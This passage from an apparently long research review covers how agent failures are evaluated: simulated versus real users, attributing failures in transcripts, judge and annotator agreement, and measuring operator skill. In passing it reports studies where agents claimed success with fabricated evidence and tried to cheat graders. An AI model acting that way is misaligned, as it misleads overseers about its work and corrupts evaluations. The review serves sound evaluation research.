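A rough calculation suggests that when real people replace simulated users, the user is responsible for more failures and the agent for fewer. In 100 conversations with simulated users, the agent would be responsible for about 24 failures and the user for about 20. With real people, the agent would be responsible for about 13 and the user for about 34. People may have caught some of the agent's errors, or a person's mistake may have ruined the conversation before the agent could make one, which is the problem of preemption again.

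The participants were also playing customers from a script. One task asks them to split a payment between two cards, then work through a series of fallback options if the agent refuses. A person may skip a line in a script that a model can follow closely. Real customers know what they want without a script, so 62% is probably a poor estimate of how often they would be to blame. The direction of the result is plausible, but confirming it would require labellers who don't know which users are real, and reruns that correct the user's supposed mistake to see whether the agent then succeeds.

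### Are simulated users too easy?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, of 451 Americans with 31 simulators on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models as simulated users than with people. The true gap may be wider, because the researchers discarded conversations in which participants followed the instructions poorly.

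Simulators are easier to serve, perhaps because they write fuller messages. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and mentioned that it did not remember the order number. The participant needed eight turns to finish the task, and GPT-4o needed three. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

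Telling a simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration on 50 tasks. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and its success rates moved further from those of people.

Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader marked as failures. The grader may have been too strict, since τ-bench has known defects, but participants may also not have noticed when the agent changed the wrong order. Some failures that Seshadri and colleagues attributed to the agent or the user could therefore be grading errors.

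### Replaying real coding sessions

Developers do much more than answer an agent's questions. In the recorded sessions of *SWE-chat* (2026), users pushed back in nearly half of turns, while agents asked for clarification in only about 3%. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a simulated developer that can also push back. They turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions into tasks, keeping those with a recoverable repository, a clear goal and a checkable result. These criteria exclude most open-ended work.

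A new agent gets the original repository and opening request. The simulated user works from an analysis of what the real user wanted and what prompted each later message. After every agent turn, the simulated user can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or ask the agent to inspect something outside the repository. By default it stays silent. For instance, if the real user complained about a missing test, the simulated user should do so only if the new agent also leaves out the test.

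To score the final repository, a language model first writes a list of weighted goals for the task, without seeing any agent's solution. A judge then inspects the repository, runs code where useful and marks each goal as met or not:

$$\text{score}=\sum_g w_g\,\mathbb{1}[g\text{ is met}]$$

The weights $w_g$ add up to 1, and a run passes if it scores at least 0.85. Even the patches from the original sessions passed only about 78% of the time. About 35% of the goals they missed concerned the process, such as explaining a change to the user, which a patch can't show. This defect affects every agent, so it distorts pass rates more than comparisons between agents.

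Intent Coverage measures how faithfully the simulated user represents the original one:

$$\text{Intent Coverage}=0.7\,I_{\text{recall}}+0.3\,I_{\text{precision}}$$

Recall measures how much of the original requests the simulated user's messages include, and precision measures how well the messages stay within those requests. Coverage ranged from 0.68 to 0.72 across seven models, so the simulated user was about equally faithful for every agent. But recall was only 0.71 to 0.74, so the simulated users never asked for a good part of what the original users wanted. In some cases the agent may already have done it.

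User Correction measures how much steering the agent needed:

$$\text{User Correction}=N_{\text{correction}}+0.2\,N_{\text{nudge}}$$

A correction states that something is wrong, and a nudge only hints at it. New requirements and neutral questions don't count.

### The same score with different amounts of help

Suppose two agents work on the login bug, and the goals are to reject empty passwords (0.4), reject null passwords (0.3), keep ordinary logins working (0.2) and add tests (0.1). Both agents meet every goal except adding tests, so both score 0.9 and pass.

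The first agent fixes the empty passwords. The user asks it to cover null passwords too, and it does. The user then hints that the login page deserves another look. These count as one new requirement and one nudge, which gives a User Correction of 0.2.

The second agent gets the same requirement, but its patch locks everyone out. When the user points this out, the agent repairs ordinary logins but lets null passwords through again. The user has to point that out too, then nudge the agent. The agent's User Correction is 2.2.

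If the second agent's operator had overlooked the null passwords, the run would have ended at 0.6 and failed. The run therefore succeeded partly because the operator noticed them, but the agent gets all the credit in the final score. A firm with inexperienced operators should prefer the first agent.

The published differences are smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of runs with an average User Correction of 1.38, and MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% with 2.17. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.92, partly because an agent that makes more mistakes gives its user more to correct. In a later experiment, *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both met about 65% of users' goals, but Opus needed an average of 6.4 messages and Sonnet 6.7.

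### Does the simulated developer notice mistakes?

Wu and colleagues showed four annotators pairs of sessions and asked which one had the real user. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a simulated user can sound real and still overlook mistakes that the real user would have caught.

Kim and colleagues tested this on 89 recorded sessions. They told one agent to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and another to avoid them. If the simulated user reacts as the real one did, the second agent should do better on a score that combines success with the number of messages needed. The second agent won 55.6% of comparisons with SWE-Together's simulator design, which was not significantly different from chance. It won 66.3% with the researchers' own design, which tracks what the user wants and whether the conditions for each request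 have arisen.

Kim and colleagues found that in 96.1% of replays with SWE-Together's design, the simulated user let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in. User Correction is therefore probably too low, especially for agents that stray far from the original session. But Kim and colleagues had a competing design and used a language model to label the errors. In 52.2% of replays with their own simulated user, it asked for work that the real user had never requested.

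Other checks suggest that simulated developers match real ones about half the time and partly match them in most other cases. Huang and colleagues compared simulated follow-up messages with real ones. About 60% of the simulated messages contained all the real requirements, 30% contained some and 11% contained none. Kim and colleagues showed 16 people replays of their own sessions. The participants said that 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not.

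Some newer designs are meant to improve on this. *UserSWE* (2026) lets the simulated user's style change during a session, as real developers' styles do. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, 2026) adds a validator that checks the simulated user's messages against the task's requirements.

### Comparing agents under one operator

Simulation is most useful for comparing agents. If every agent works with a simulated user that has the same goal, knowledge and rules, a difference in success that persists over many runs must come from the agents or from how they interact with that user. But the result may not hold for a different user. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol ranked first of five models on tasks where the user's later requests did not depend on what happened during the session, but fourth on tasks where some of those requests did. Each model attempted each task only once, so the exact ranks are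 uncertain.

The choice of simulator can also change the scores. With GPT-4o as the agent, Seshadri and colleagues measured a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested two user personas on 75 coding tasks. GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of the tasks with a neutral user. With a terse, demanding user, GPT 5.5 solved 25.3% and Opus 4.8 solved 22.7%, a difference of only two tasks that could easily be chance.

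A simulated user can also cause failures by leaving out requirements. About 12% of the failure labels in SWE-INTERACT were for requirements that the user never mentioned. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute these to the simulator, but the agent may share responsibility for some of them. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could say more.

A firm can't infer how often its own staff or customers will fail from a failure rate measured with simulated users. It also can't correct the rate by subtracting a fixed amount, because the simulator's error changes with task difficulty and the people involved. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking of agents holds. They also warn that their findings may not extend to coding, which needs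 its own comparison with human users.

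## Can a transcript show the cause of a failure?

Seshadri and colleagues read transcripts to divide the blame for failed customer-service conversations between agents and users. Most failure attribution works this way, because reading a run takes less effort than repeating it. People who read the same transcript often agree on what went wrong and roughly when. But a diagnosis based on reading remains a hypothesis until someone changes the suspected cause and runs the agent again.

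### Tracing an error back to its cause

The visible error can appear many steps after its cause. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5, using the Terminus 2 scaffold, had to build a website in a Git repository and commit it. At step 2, the agent searched for the repository and tried to move into its folder. The command printed nothing, which the agent took for success. It was still outside the repository, and it wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder without seeing an error message. At step 23, it tried to add its work to the repository, and Git returned an error because the folder wasn't in one.

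To attribute this failure, an evaluator would first rule out faults in the task and the environment, such as a missing repository. If the search found nothing, the command would have left the agent in the same folder and reported no error. The search could have found nothing because the agent looked in the wrong place or because the environment had no repository. The part of the transcript that Zhao and colleagues print fits both explanations, but running the reference solution in the same environment would show which is correct.

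Next, the evaluator looks for the decisive error, the one that determined the outcome. It may not be the first error in the transcript, since 71% of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues examined contained at least one error. In the website run, the decisive error is at step 2, where the agent assumed it had changed folders.

The evaluator then names the part of the system responsible for the failure. The model is the obvious candidate, because it could have checked which folder it was in. The scaffold is also a candidate, because it would have exposed the mistake at once if it had reported the current folder after every command.

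Finally, the evaluator tests the diagnosis. They can restart the run from step 2 several times with a command that prints the current folder, and compare the success rate with that of unchanged restarts. They can also change the scaffold so that it always reports the folder. If both changes help, both parts pass the but-for test. If neither helps, the site might have failed its tests even in the right folder.

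Zhao and colleagues based their labels only on reading the transcripts. Some debugging tools also test hypotheses about a failure by intervening in the run and executing it again. *Dittany* (2026) describes one such tool, called DoVer.

### Three points in a failed run

Zhao and colleagues labelled 1,184 failed runs by seven models in three scaffolds, all on the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. They marked up to three steps in each run.

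| Point | Meaning | Website run | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive error, $t_{\text{err}}$ | The error that determined the failure | Step 2 | Step 7 |
| Point of no return, $t_{\text{lock}}$ | The point after which the agent never got back on course | Step 6 | About step 12 |
| First visible failure, $t_{\text{obs}}$ | The first observable sign that something was wrong | Step 23 | About step 16 |

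The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so a typical one went wrong in its first quarter and showed no sign of it for about nine more steps. Within individual runs, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, though about a fifth of the runs had a gap of more than ten. Agents therefore usually had less time to recover than the roughly five steps between the overall medians would suggest.

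"Point of no return" is somewhat misleading, because it only means that the annotators saw no successful recovery afterwards. If the repository existed, the agent in the website run could have moved its finished pages there at step 22, or even after Git's error message.

The first visible failure can also come before the point of no return, as when an agent sees an error message and carries on. Successful and failed runs contained visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal before the point of no return in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Hindsight may explain some of this difference, since annotators who know that a run failed may be less likely to count a cursory check as a response.

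Failures are much harder to recognise without hindsight. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 runs, without the outcomes, and asked whether each run had already passed the point of no return. When it said a run had, it was right 82% of the time. But it caught only 18% of the runs that had passed that point when given just the task's name, and 29% when also given the main requirements. For runs in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the share it caught rose from 3% to 22%. A reader who doesn't know what the task required is unlikely to notice that the agent left something out.

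### Labels for causes

The same annotators sorted the decisive errors into nine types in three groups. They called 57.9% of the errors epistemic, meaning that the agent ignored, forgot or misread information available to it. Another 32.8% came from a lack of knowledge or skill, and 9.4% from the environment. The most common type, at 30.7%, was acting on a false premise. For example, one agent saw the message "sudo: not found", which means only that a program for gaining administrator rights is missing. It concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder it needed, so it created the folder somewhere else.

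These labels describe the agent's behaviour but don't identify which component caused it. There is no label for a scaffold that hid a message, an operator who left out a requirement, or a test that rejected correct work. Yet the scaffold seems to affect the results. Annotators labelled 57% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures in OpenHands as epistemic, compared with 80% of its failures in Terminus 2. Each figure is based on fewer than 60 failures, so chance could explain part of the gap, but it would still be risky to attribute the 80% to the model alone.

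The sample also leaves out many failures that probably began outside the model. Of the 5,040 planned runs, 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of infrastructure or scaffold problems. The researchers could not annotate incomplete transcripts, so the 9.4% understates how often the environment stops an agent.

Other schemes start from the software or from the repair. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) links faults to the component where they arise, the symptoms they produce and their root causes. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) condenses an earlier list of 14 failure modes in teams of agents into four categories and matches each with a repair. These schemes are usually more useful to developers, who can't tell from "acted on a false premise" what to change. But a scaffold bug that appears only when the model responds in an unusual way is hard to classify under any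 scheme that assigns each failure to one component.

### How well do annotators agree?

Studies of labels usually report Cohen's kappa, which is calculated as follows:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of cases on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions.

Suppose two annotators decide whether the agent or the task caused each of 100 failures. Both choose the agent for 85 failures and the task for 5. They disagree on the other 10, and each annotator chooses the agent in five of those. They agree on 90% of cases, but each chooses the agent 90% of the time, so they would agree on $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$ by chance. Kappa is therefore $(0.90-0.82)/(1-0.82)\approx0.44$. Jarmak, who uses the same numbers, adds that if both annotators gave the same single answer for every failure, they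 would always agree but kappa would be undefined.

In *Repair or Resample?*, three annotators separately labeled each failed run. Their agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people), was 0.62 for the main category of failure and 0.81 for the type of step at which the run failed. All three picked exactly the same step in 74% of runs, and at least two did in 96%. They seem to have found it easier to agree on where a run failed than on why.

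Zhao and colleagues report higher agreement, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94 for their main labels. However, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted every label before two people reviewed it, so the reviewers may have agreed partly because neither changed the draft.

Even if readers agree perfectly on what caused a failure, their labels can be wrong. If the transcript leaves out the evidence that an environment was broken, for example, two careful readers can both blame the agent.

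### Judges that can run the code

*Verifying the Verifiers* introduces AutoTriage, a system that uses a language model to judge whether a failure reflects a limitation of the agent or a defect in the task, and lets the model look beyond the transcript. The paper tests three models with three levels of access. At the lowest level, the judge reads only text. At the next, it can also look through the files, and at the highest it has a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment) in which it can run code and tests.

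Human annotators labelled 158 cases from two benchmarks, agreeing with a kappa above 0.84. On the software engineering benchmark, their kappa was 0.93, and the best model judge, GPT-5.2 Codex with sandbox access, reached 0.83. Sandbox access helped some models more than others, and the weaker judges attributed too many failures to the task.

The 0.83 is a strong result, though it may be slightly too high because it comes from the best of nine combinations. More importantly, AutoTriage only separates agent failures from task defects. It does not identify whether the model or the scaffold caused an agent failure.

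A judge may need more than the text of a transcript. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which covers 100 research tasks, found that a judge can detect many errors only by recalculating a number from the agent's code. These errors include results in the wrong units and test data that has leaked into training. The paper's judge therefore works in the same environment as the agent did and reruns calculations that need little compute when a claim looks suspicious. Some of the transcripts are also more than four million characters long, so the judge uses search tools instead of reading them in full.

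The grader's records can matter as much as the agent's. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes failures in which the agent's patch interferes with the patch that installs the hidden tests. In the transcript, these failures look like any other failed run. The paper's system collects the grader's execution record and the reason the run stopped, and it treats each attribution as a hypothesis that could prove false.

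For agents that operate a computer through its screen, screenshots are part of the evidence. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), removing the screenshots changed 12 verdicts by a Codex judge and 13 by a Claude judge. The number of successful runs identified as wrongly marked failures fell from 14 to 8 for the Codex judge and from 10 to 6 for the Claude judge.

A judge also cannot rely on the agent's account of what happened. Zhao and colleagues found that agents claimed success with fabricated evidence in 26% of failed runs, usually starting at or after the point of no return. In another 24%, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, so its explanation of the failure would have misled anyone who relied on it.

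### Finding the faulty step

AutoTriage doesn't have to identify where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced the best-known benchmark for that task, Who&When, in 2025. The benchmark contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and labels the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) collects published results on the two sets of runs, one from systems built by an algorithm and the other from systems built by people. The table shows how often each method identified the correct step.

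| Method | Built by algorithm (126 runs) | Built by hand (58 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Best result in the original work | 25.4% | 8.6% |
| AgenTracer-8B, a model trained for the job | 42.9% | 20.7% |
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | 27.6% |
| CHIEF | – | 29.3% |
| Best of three simple rules | 15.9% (always first) | 12.1% (always last) |

Accuracy has at least doubled on both sets, but the best methods still miss about half of the steps in one and 70% in the other. The hand-built systems are harder to diagnose partly because their runs average 52 steps, versus 9 for the others.

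The simple rules always name the first, middle or last step without reading the run. On the hand-built systems, always naming the last step beat the best original method. On the other set, always naming the second step scored 26.0%, slightly more than the best original method. RAFFLES and AgenTracer-8B did much better than that, so reading the transcript can help.

Some apparent mistakes are disagreements about which step to look for. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, which introduces 115 annotated failures, looks for the step at which a run becomes unrecoverable. In the website run that would be step 6, while a judge looking for the decisive error should answer step 2. Naagarajan and Streif found that a judge's accuracy on one set of customer-service failures rose from 41% to 85% when they told it which convention the labels followed.

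### Scores that don't require understanding

Simple rules work best where agents tend to give up. Naagarajan and Streif ran Llama agents on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench and found that always naming the last step was correct for 67%, 88% or 96% of failures, depending on the agent and the type of task. GPT-4o read the runs and did worse than this rule every time.

In most of these failures, the agent never took a harmful action. It might look up a customer's booking and then transfer the customer to a human without making the requested change. Such a run has no obvious faulty step, so the labels mark the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always the end. In 14 of the 34 failures behind the 88% figure, the agent took only one step, so the rule could not have been wrong.

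Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method exceeds the best simple rule:

$$L=\text{accuracy of the method}-\text{accuracy of the best simple rule}$$

On the Who&When systems built by algorithm, RAFFLES has a lift $L$ of $51.6-15.9=35.7$ points. On the τ-bench failures where the rule scores 96%, a method that scored 90% would have a lift of $90-96=-6$ points.

The wording of a run can also reveal which step went wrong. Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, creates failures by adding an instruction that makes the agent go wrong at a chosen step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in 310 of 311 runs by one of the benchmark's agents, the written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. Picking the last step with any reasoning was therefore correct 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1.

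Small models trained on these labels scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, leaving the error where it was, those models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points. The trained models had mostly learned to detect where the text stopped, so a developer who chose a judge by its score on the original benchmark would have picked one of them.

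Planted errors may also be a poor guide to natural ones. On AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both, GPT-4.1 and a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time each found 50.3% of the errors. The classifier found 66% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. All of the coding failures were planted, so the type of task may explain some of this difference. Evaluators normally want to explain natural failures, so GPT-4.1 would be the better choice despite the equal overall scores.

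### Does every failure have a decisive step?

Naagarajan and Streif tested this by replaying failed runs. Each τ-bench task comes with a list of correct actions. After each step of a failed run, they applied the remaining correct actions and checked whether the database could still reach the right final state. A step was decisive if the database could reach that state before the step but not after it. For example, an agent that exchanges the wrong item may make the correct exchange impossible.

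Of 596 failures by Llama-3.1-8B, only 66 (11%) had a decisive step, meaning a single action that made success impossible. The share was 36% for the airline tasks and 2% for the retail tasks. In most of the other failures, the correct actions would still have worked when the agent stopped. On a sample of failures that did have a decisive step, the best simple rule for finding it was right 44% of the time, about the same as random guessing (43%). Always naming the last step had scored high because of the labelling convention.

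The share was much higher for GPT-4.1 on τ²-bench, at 63% of 60 retail failures and 87.4% of 199 telecom failures. Before using the test there, the researchers checked whether it reproduced the benchmark's verdicts on complete runs. It matched them on all 100 telecom runs they checked but only 80 of 100 airline runs, so they left out the airline tasks.

They also replayed 198 failed runs by a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, applying the reference repair after each step and running the tests. The paper reports a result of 7.6%, but it is unclear what this measures. By the paper's definition, it is the share of failures with a decisive step, which would be 15 runs, but an appendix reports finding that step in 120. The 7.6% is more likely the share of runs that the repair could still rescue. If so, it measures nearly the opposite of the telecom figure, and comparing the two would be a mistake.

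A looser version of the test supports this interpretation. In this version, a run is repairable if the reference patch can still be applied to the agent's files, even if the tests then fail. By this standard, 52.4% of the runs were beyond repair. The figure under the strict version must be at least as high, because a patch that can't be applied can't make the tests pass. If only 7.6% of the runs were still repairable under the strict version, 92.4% were beyond repair, which is 40 percentage points more than under the looser one.

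The strict version can count a run as lost because the agent broke something that the reference patch doesn't touch, and the loose version can count a run as saved even though the repaired program doesn't work. Both probably exaggerate the number of lost coding runs. The reference patch often can't be applied because the agent has edited the same lines, which is likely when the agent is working in the right place. A coding agent can also usually undo its edits with one command and start again. A customer-service agent that has cancelled the wrong order may have no way to restore it, so a point of no return is more meaningful in customer service than in coding.

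### What counts as the agent's failure?

Even with good labels, the number of failures attributed to agents depends on which runs the evaluator excludes. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) created 20 very long software tasks, such as writing a C compiler, with time limits of two to ten hours. They analysed 746 failed runs on ten of the tasks. The main experiment had only 650 runs on ten tasks, so some of the failed runs must have come from elsewhere. They excluded 141 runs in which the infrastructure or scaffold crashed before the agent did anything, and 79 in which the transcript gave too little evidence. They attributed the other 526 to the agent and used GPT-5.5 to label the reasons.

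| Reason | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted code was wrong or didn't work | 219 | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 165 | 31.4% |
| The agent tried to cheat the grader | 81 | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 40 | 7.6% |
| The agent's own checks were inadequate | 21 | 4.0% |

By this count, the agent was responsible for 71% of the failures. But the agents did not know their time limits, so someone could reasonably blame the timeouts on the evaluator's choice of limit. Attributing all the timeouts to the evaluator would reduce the agent's share to 361 runs, or 48%. Counting the 79 unclear runs against the agent instead would raise its share to 605 runs, or 81%. Both alternatives are extreme. In one of the timeouts, for instance, the agent's program passed only 43% of the main tests after three hours, so a somewhat longer limit might not have prevented the failure.

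The reasons also depend on the rules for choosing between them. GPT-5.5 found signs of inadequate checking in 524 of the 526 runs, but each run could have only one main reason, and inadequate checking was the main one in just 21. Desai and colleagues suggest that better testing by the agent could have exposed most of the faults before submission, but a reader of the table might conclude that it would hardly help. They also note that they relied on a single judge and did not measure its agreement with others.

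None of the five reasons covers an unfair test or an unclear instruction. Desai and colleagues checked their tasks before release, but human review has missed many defects in other benchmarks. Failures caused by any remaining defect would probably count as the agent's. "The agent" also includes the harness that runs the model. With GPT-5.5, cheating accounted for 57% of failures in the Terminus 2 harness and 24% in the Codex harness.

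### What the operator knew but did not write

Some of the missing evidence is easy to record. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that the transcripts in existing attribution benchmarks contain what the agents wrote but omit the inputs and context that developers use when debugging. Better logging would capture these, but not what the operator knew and never typed.

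If an agent rejects every empty password and locks out the company's old door scanners, a reader who doesn't know about the scanners will see a successful run. If the operator complains afterwards, the transcript will include the complaint but won't show whether the operator already knew about the scanners or only found out when the doors failed. An annotator might decide that the agent acted on a false premise, because it assumed nothing relied on empty passwords.

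Asking the operator after the failure helps, but people's memories of what they knew are unreliable once they have seen the result. Before the run, an evaluator could instead ask operators to list everything the finished work has to do and keep the list hidden from the agent. Simulated users already have a hidden list of this kind. If a requirement on the list is missing from the operator's messages, the omission may have caused the failure. The evaluator can test this by adding the requirement to the request and running the agent again.

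## How can a study hold operator skill constant?

Operator skill is how well a person gets results from an agent, as distinct from how well they do the task alone. Even with a full list of what the operator knew, researchers can't tell whether a more skilled operator would have succeeded with the same agent. To find out, they have to change either the operator or the model and hold everything else constant. A good design keeps differences in skill between participants from distorting the comparison, but the result still applies only to people about as skilled as the participants.

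### What each design estimates

Many of these experiments measure uplift, which is how much access to an AI tool changes a person's speed or output. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts them with evaluations that only compare AI systems with one another. The table lists the main designs.

| Design | What it estimates | Skill differences between people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
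| Randomise AI access for each task | Effect of having AI, for these people | Skill at working alone cancels out | People have to do some tasks without AI |
| Randomise AI access for each person | Effect of having AI, including habits that build up over time | Even out on average in large groups | Needs many people |
| Randomise which model each person gets | Effect of replacing one model with another | Even out on average in large groups | Doesn't show the benefit over having no AI |
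| Have every operator use every model | Effects of operator and model, and their interaction | Cancel out, and researchers can measure them | Learning carries over between models |
| Follow the same people when a model is withdrawn | Effect of losing that model in ordinary work | Stable differences cancel out | Something else may change at the same time |

Designs that take AI away from people are becoming harder to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers now decline to take part because they don't want to work without AI, which probably makes the tools look less useful than they are. Comparing two models avoids this problem, and adding a model to an existing trial can be cheap. In its lessons from a $1.9 million biology trial, METR (2026) notes that most of the costs are fixed once the participants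 have signed up.

Crossing operators with models takes more planning than crossing scaffolds with models, because a person who has solved a task remembers the solution. Researchers can avoid this problem by using two sets of tasks. Half of the operators do set A with the old model and set B with the new one, and the other half do the reverse. Each model is then tested on both sets, so any difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out. Half of each group should also start with the new model and half with the old, because practice would otherwise favour whichever model came second.

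### What cancels out within a person

Suppose that person $i$ takes time $T_{ij}$ on task $j$, and that

$$\log T_{ij}=a_i+d_j-\tau_iX_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is how slow the person is without AI, $d_j$ is the difficulty of the task, $X_{ij}$ is 1 if the person has AI and 0 if not, $\tau_i$ is the time AI saves this person, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random variation. If the study randomly chooses which tasks the person does with AI, the two groups of tasks are equally difficult on average. Subtracting the person's average with AI from their average without it then removes $a_i$ and leaves $\tau_i$.

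Operator skill matters only when the person uses AI, so it is part of $\tau_i$, the effect of AI on person $i$. A within-person trial of AI against no AI therefore removes differences in programming ability but not in the ability to use the agent. If the trial instead compares two models, any skill that helps equally with both also cancels out, and only skill that helps more with one model than the other still affects the result.

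In the invented firm with novice and expert operators, a perfect within-person study would find that the new model adds 5 points if it tested only novices and 25 if it tested only experts. With equal numbers of each, it would find an average of 15, which is correct for neither group. The firm could also raise the novices' gain from 5 points to 25 by training them, without changing the model. For such reasons, results may differ widely between groups. According to *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of an earlier METR trial, repeated trials could find anything from a large speed-up to a large slowdown if effects vary between populations as much as they do in medicine and economics.

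Comparisons between different people have a worse problem, because the developers and their projects can differ along with the model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) demonstrates this with GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that are merged if accepted. The pull requests came from seven days in July and August 2026. Within a week, developers had merged 91.7% of those that named Claude Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Claude Fable 5, even though Fable 5 scores about 11 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Opus 4.8's lead was 2.1 points among developers who used both models, but only 0.9 points (95% interval −1.7 to +3.5) when the comparison was limited to the same developer working on the same project.

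About 42% of the variation in whether a pull request is merged reflects differences between developers, including their projects and reviewing habits. A leaderboard that pools everyone's pull requests therefore mostly compares the people who chose each model. Hua found the same problem with automated tests and builds. After the release of Opus 5, the share of pull requests that failed a check fell from 22.8% to 11.0%, but only because different developers were opening them.

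Comparing one developer's results across models can also mislead, because the developer may save the hardest jobs for the strongest model, which makes that model look worse. To avoid this, chance or some outside event has to decide who uses which model.

### Are people who are good alone also good with AI?

An ordinary programming test could measure operator skill if that skill were the same as programming ability. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) tested whether the skill of solving problems alone is separate from the skill of solving them with AI. They used data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People averaged 55.5% alone. After adjusting for question difficulty and individual ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimated that GPT-4o added 24 percentage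 points and Llama added 16.

The analysis uses item response theory, as Ge and colleagues did for models and scaffolds, but estimates two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. This version predicted held-out answers better than a version with a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.54.

That figure is uncertain because most people answered only three questions alone. Among those who answered six, the correlation was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79). Squaring the correlations shows that ability when working alone predicts 12% of the variation in ability with AI by the first estimate and 41% by the second. A firm that picked its best programmers to supervise agents would probably do better than one that picked at random, but it would miss some of its best operators.

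Riedl and Weidmann also estimated how much each skill affects the chance of a correct answer. An advantage in solo ability that would raise someone's chance from 50% to 73% when working alone would raise it only to about 61% with AI. Being one standard deviation above average in the part of collaborative skill that solo ability doesn't predict would raise the chance with AI from 50% to about 66%.

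The researchers had language models rate how well each person's prompts took account of what the AI knew and could do. People with higher ratings did better with AI, but the ratings had no clear association with how well people did alone. The AI also gave better replies when a person's rating on a question was higher than usual for them. These results don't prove that thinking about the AI's knowledge caused the improvement, because the ratings are based on the prompts, and a clear prompt gets a better reply whatever its writer was thinking. People also find this quality hard to judge, and a single human rater's reliability was only 0.13 on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent ratings.

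Operator skill is also hard to measure because a score obtained with one model may not carry over to another. In a second dataset, 1,621 people did classification and reasoning tasks, some of them with written advice from an AI that they couldn't question. On some tasks, people differed almost as much in how readily they followed the advice as in their own judgement. Someone who accepts all the advice will look skilled with a model that is usually right and unskilled with one that is usually wrong.

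The participants in Riedl and Weidmann's study answered short questions with old chatbots. Supervising a coding agent for several hours also involves writing a specification, noticing when the work goes wrong and testing the result, so the correlation could be higher or lower for that kind of task. Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individuals, because a few questions can't establish anyone's rank. Their results are a reason to measure operator skill separately, but they don't provide a ready-made test.

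### Training, practice and expert operators

Researchers can give participants a pre-test of a few tasks with an agent, then balance the groups by score or adjust the results for it. Participants should also check the agent's work, preferably including some that is wrong, so that the pre-test identifies people who accept everything. If researchers can run only one kind of pre-test, Riedl and Weidmann's results suggest testing people with AI rather than alone. Even at the higher correlation of 0.64, adjusting for a perfect measure of solo ability would leave 59% of the variation in ability with AI unexplained.

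Asking about experience is easier. A survey by METR (2026) asks people separately how long they have programmed, used language models for programming and used AI agents for programming, since someone with 20 years of programming experience may have used agents for only a month. But experience is only a rough guide to skill. People who get good results from agents are more likely to keep using them, so experienced users could be more successful even if nobody learned anything. Following the same people from their first task would separate learning from this selection effect.

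Training brings operators closer to the same skill level, but it changes which operators the result applies to. A firm that plans to hand out an agent without training needs to know its effect on untrained people. Training can also teach participants about the tasks, not just the tool. If only the group with AI is trained, the tool's measured effect will include some of what they learned about the tasks. It is unclear what to teach, and METR lists how to get novices to draw out what new models can do as an open problem.

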